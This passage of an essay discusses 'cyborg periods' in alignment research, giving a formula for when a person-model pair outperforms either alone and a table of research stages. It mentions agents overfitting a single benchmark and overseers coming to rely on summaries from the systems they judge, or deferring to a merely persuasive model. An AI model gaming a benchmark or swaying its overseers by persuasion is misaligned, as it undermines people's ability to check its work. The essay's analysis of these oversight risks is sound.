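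The open-ended test and the test against known failures both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model alone can't explain why the second went so much better. In the second test, people had already chosen the failures, validated the benchmarks and decided what would count as an improvement. An agent could try a bad idea, see a low score half an hour later, and move on. In the open-ended test, the agent had to decide for itself whether a weak result came from a wrong idea or a flawed experiment.

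### Cyborg periods

People may need to work with AI systems for only part of the time it takes to automate a field. *Cyborg Periods*, a forum post from February 2023, divides the change into three stages. In the first, people do best alone. In the second, the cyborg period, a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. In the third, the AI system does best alone. In chess, a person with a program could beat the program alone for some years, until programs improved so much that the person's changes mostly made the moves worse. Other fields may enter and leave their cyborg periods at quite different times.

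The earlier calculation about a person and a model who answer the same questions can show how long a period lasts. If the person is right with probability p and the model with probability m, their mistakes are independent, and the person picks the right answer in a share q of the cases where exactly one of them is right, the pair beats both partners when

p × m + q × [p × (1 − m) + m × (1 − p)] > the larger of p and m

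If p is 60% and q is 80%, the pair outperforms either one alone when the model's accuracy is between about 27% and 86%. The person should ignore the model below that range and accept all its answers above it. If q rises to 90%, the range widens to between 14% and 93%. A tool that improves a researcher's judgement therefore makes the cyborg period longer, while a faster-improving model makes it shorter.

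Different parts of alignment research seem to be at different stages in 2026. The table is a judgement based on the experiments above and the experience of theorists such as Lorell.

| Part of the work | What agents can do | Likely stage |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and running a specified experiment | Nearly all of it | Near the end of the cyborg period |
| Finding a method that improves a trusted score | Beat people's first ideas | At or past the end |
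| Proving a stated conjecture | Sometimes succeed alone | Late in the period |
| Answering an open empirical question | Do the engineering but choose badly | In the period |
| Finding new definitions and theories | Find known facts, rarely new ideas | At or before the start |

The fourth row is the least certain because Kirgis and colleagues tested only agents working alone. An experienced researcher seems well placed to help an agent that runs experiments well but abandons good ideas too early. Whether the two together would outperform a researcher who used no AI, and by how much, is still a guess.

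### Choosing questions, judging results, deciding what to trust

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. Someone has to notice that a failure matters and find a way to measure it before agents can reduce it. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of measure greatly affects the result, since the methods of agents that optimised for a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. New or rare failures are even harder to address because they may have no benchmark.

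They suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The open-ended test suggests that people are also needed to decide which objection to a study is fatal. The AI reviewers could list the faults, but someone had to tell the agents that one fault meant starting again.

Deciding what to trust is the hardest of these tasks to hand over. In the early stages of automation described in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, people judge whether results hold outside the experiment, whether an improved score reflects better behaviour, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Later, agents propose the research programmes and assemble more of the safety assessment, while people act more like a research funder evaluating results. They read far less of the underlying work, so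 their judgement depends more on summaries by the systems they are judging.

Chess players could tell that their cyborg period had ended when human-computer pairs stopped beating computers alone. Researchers who work with benchmarks can similarly compare an agent alone with an agent assisted by a person. Conceptual alignment research has no comparable test. A researcher could keep overruling a model that had become the better judge, or defer to one that had only become more persuasive, and the mistake might go unnoticed for years.
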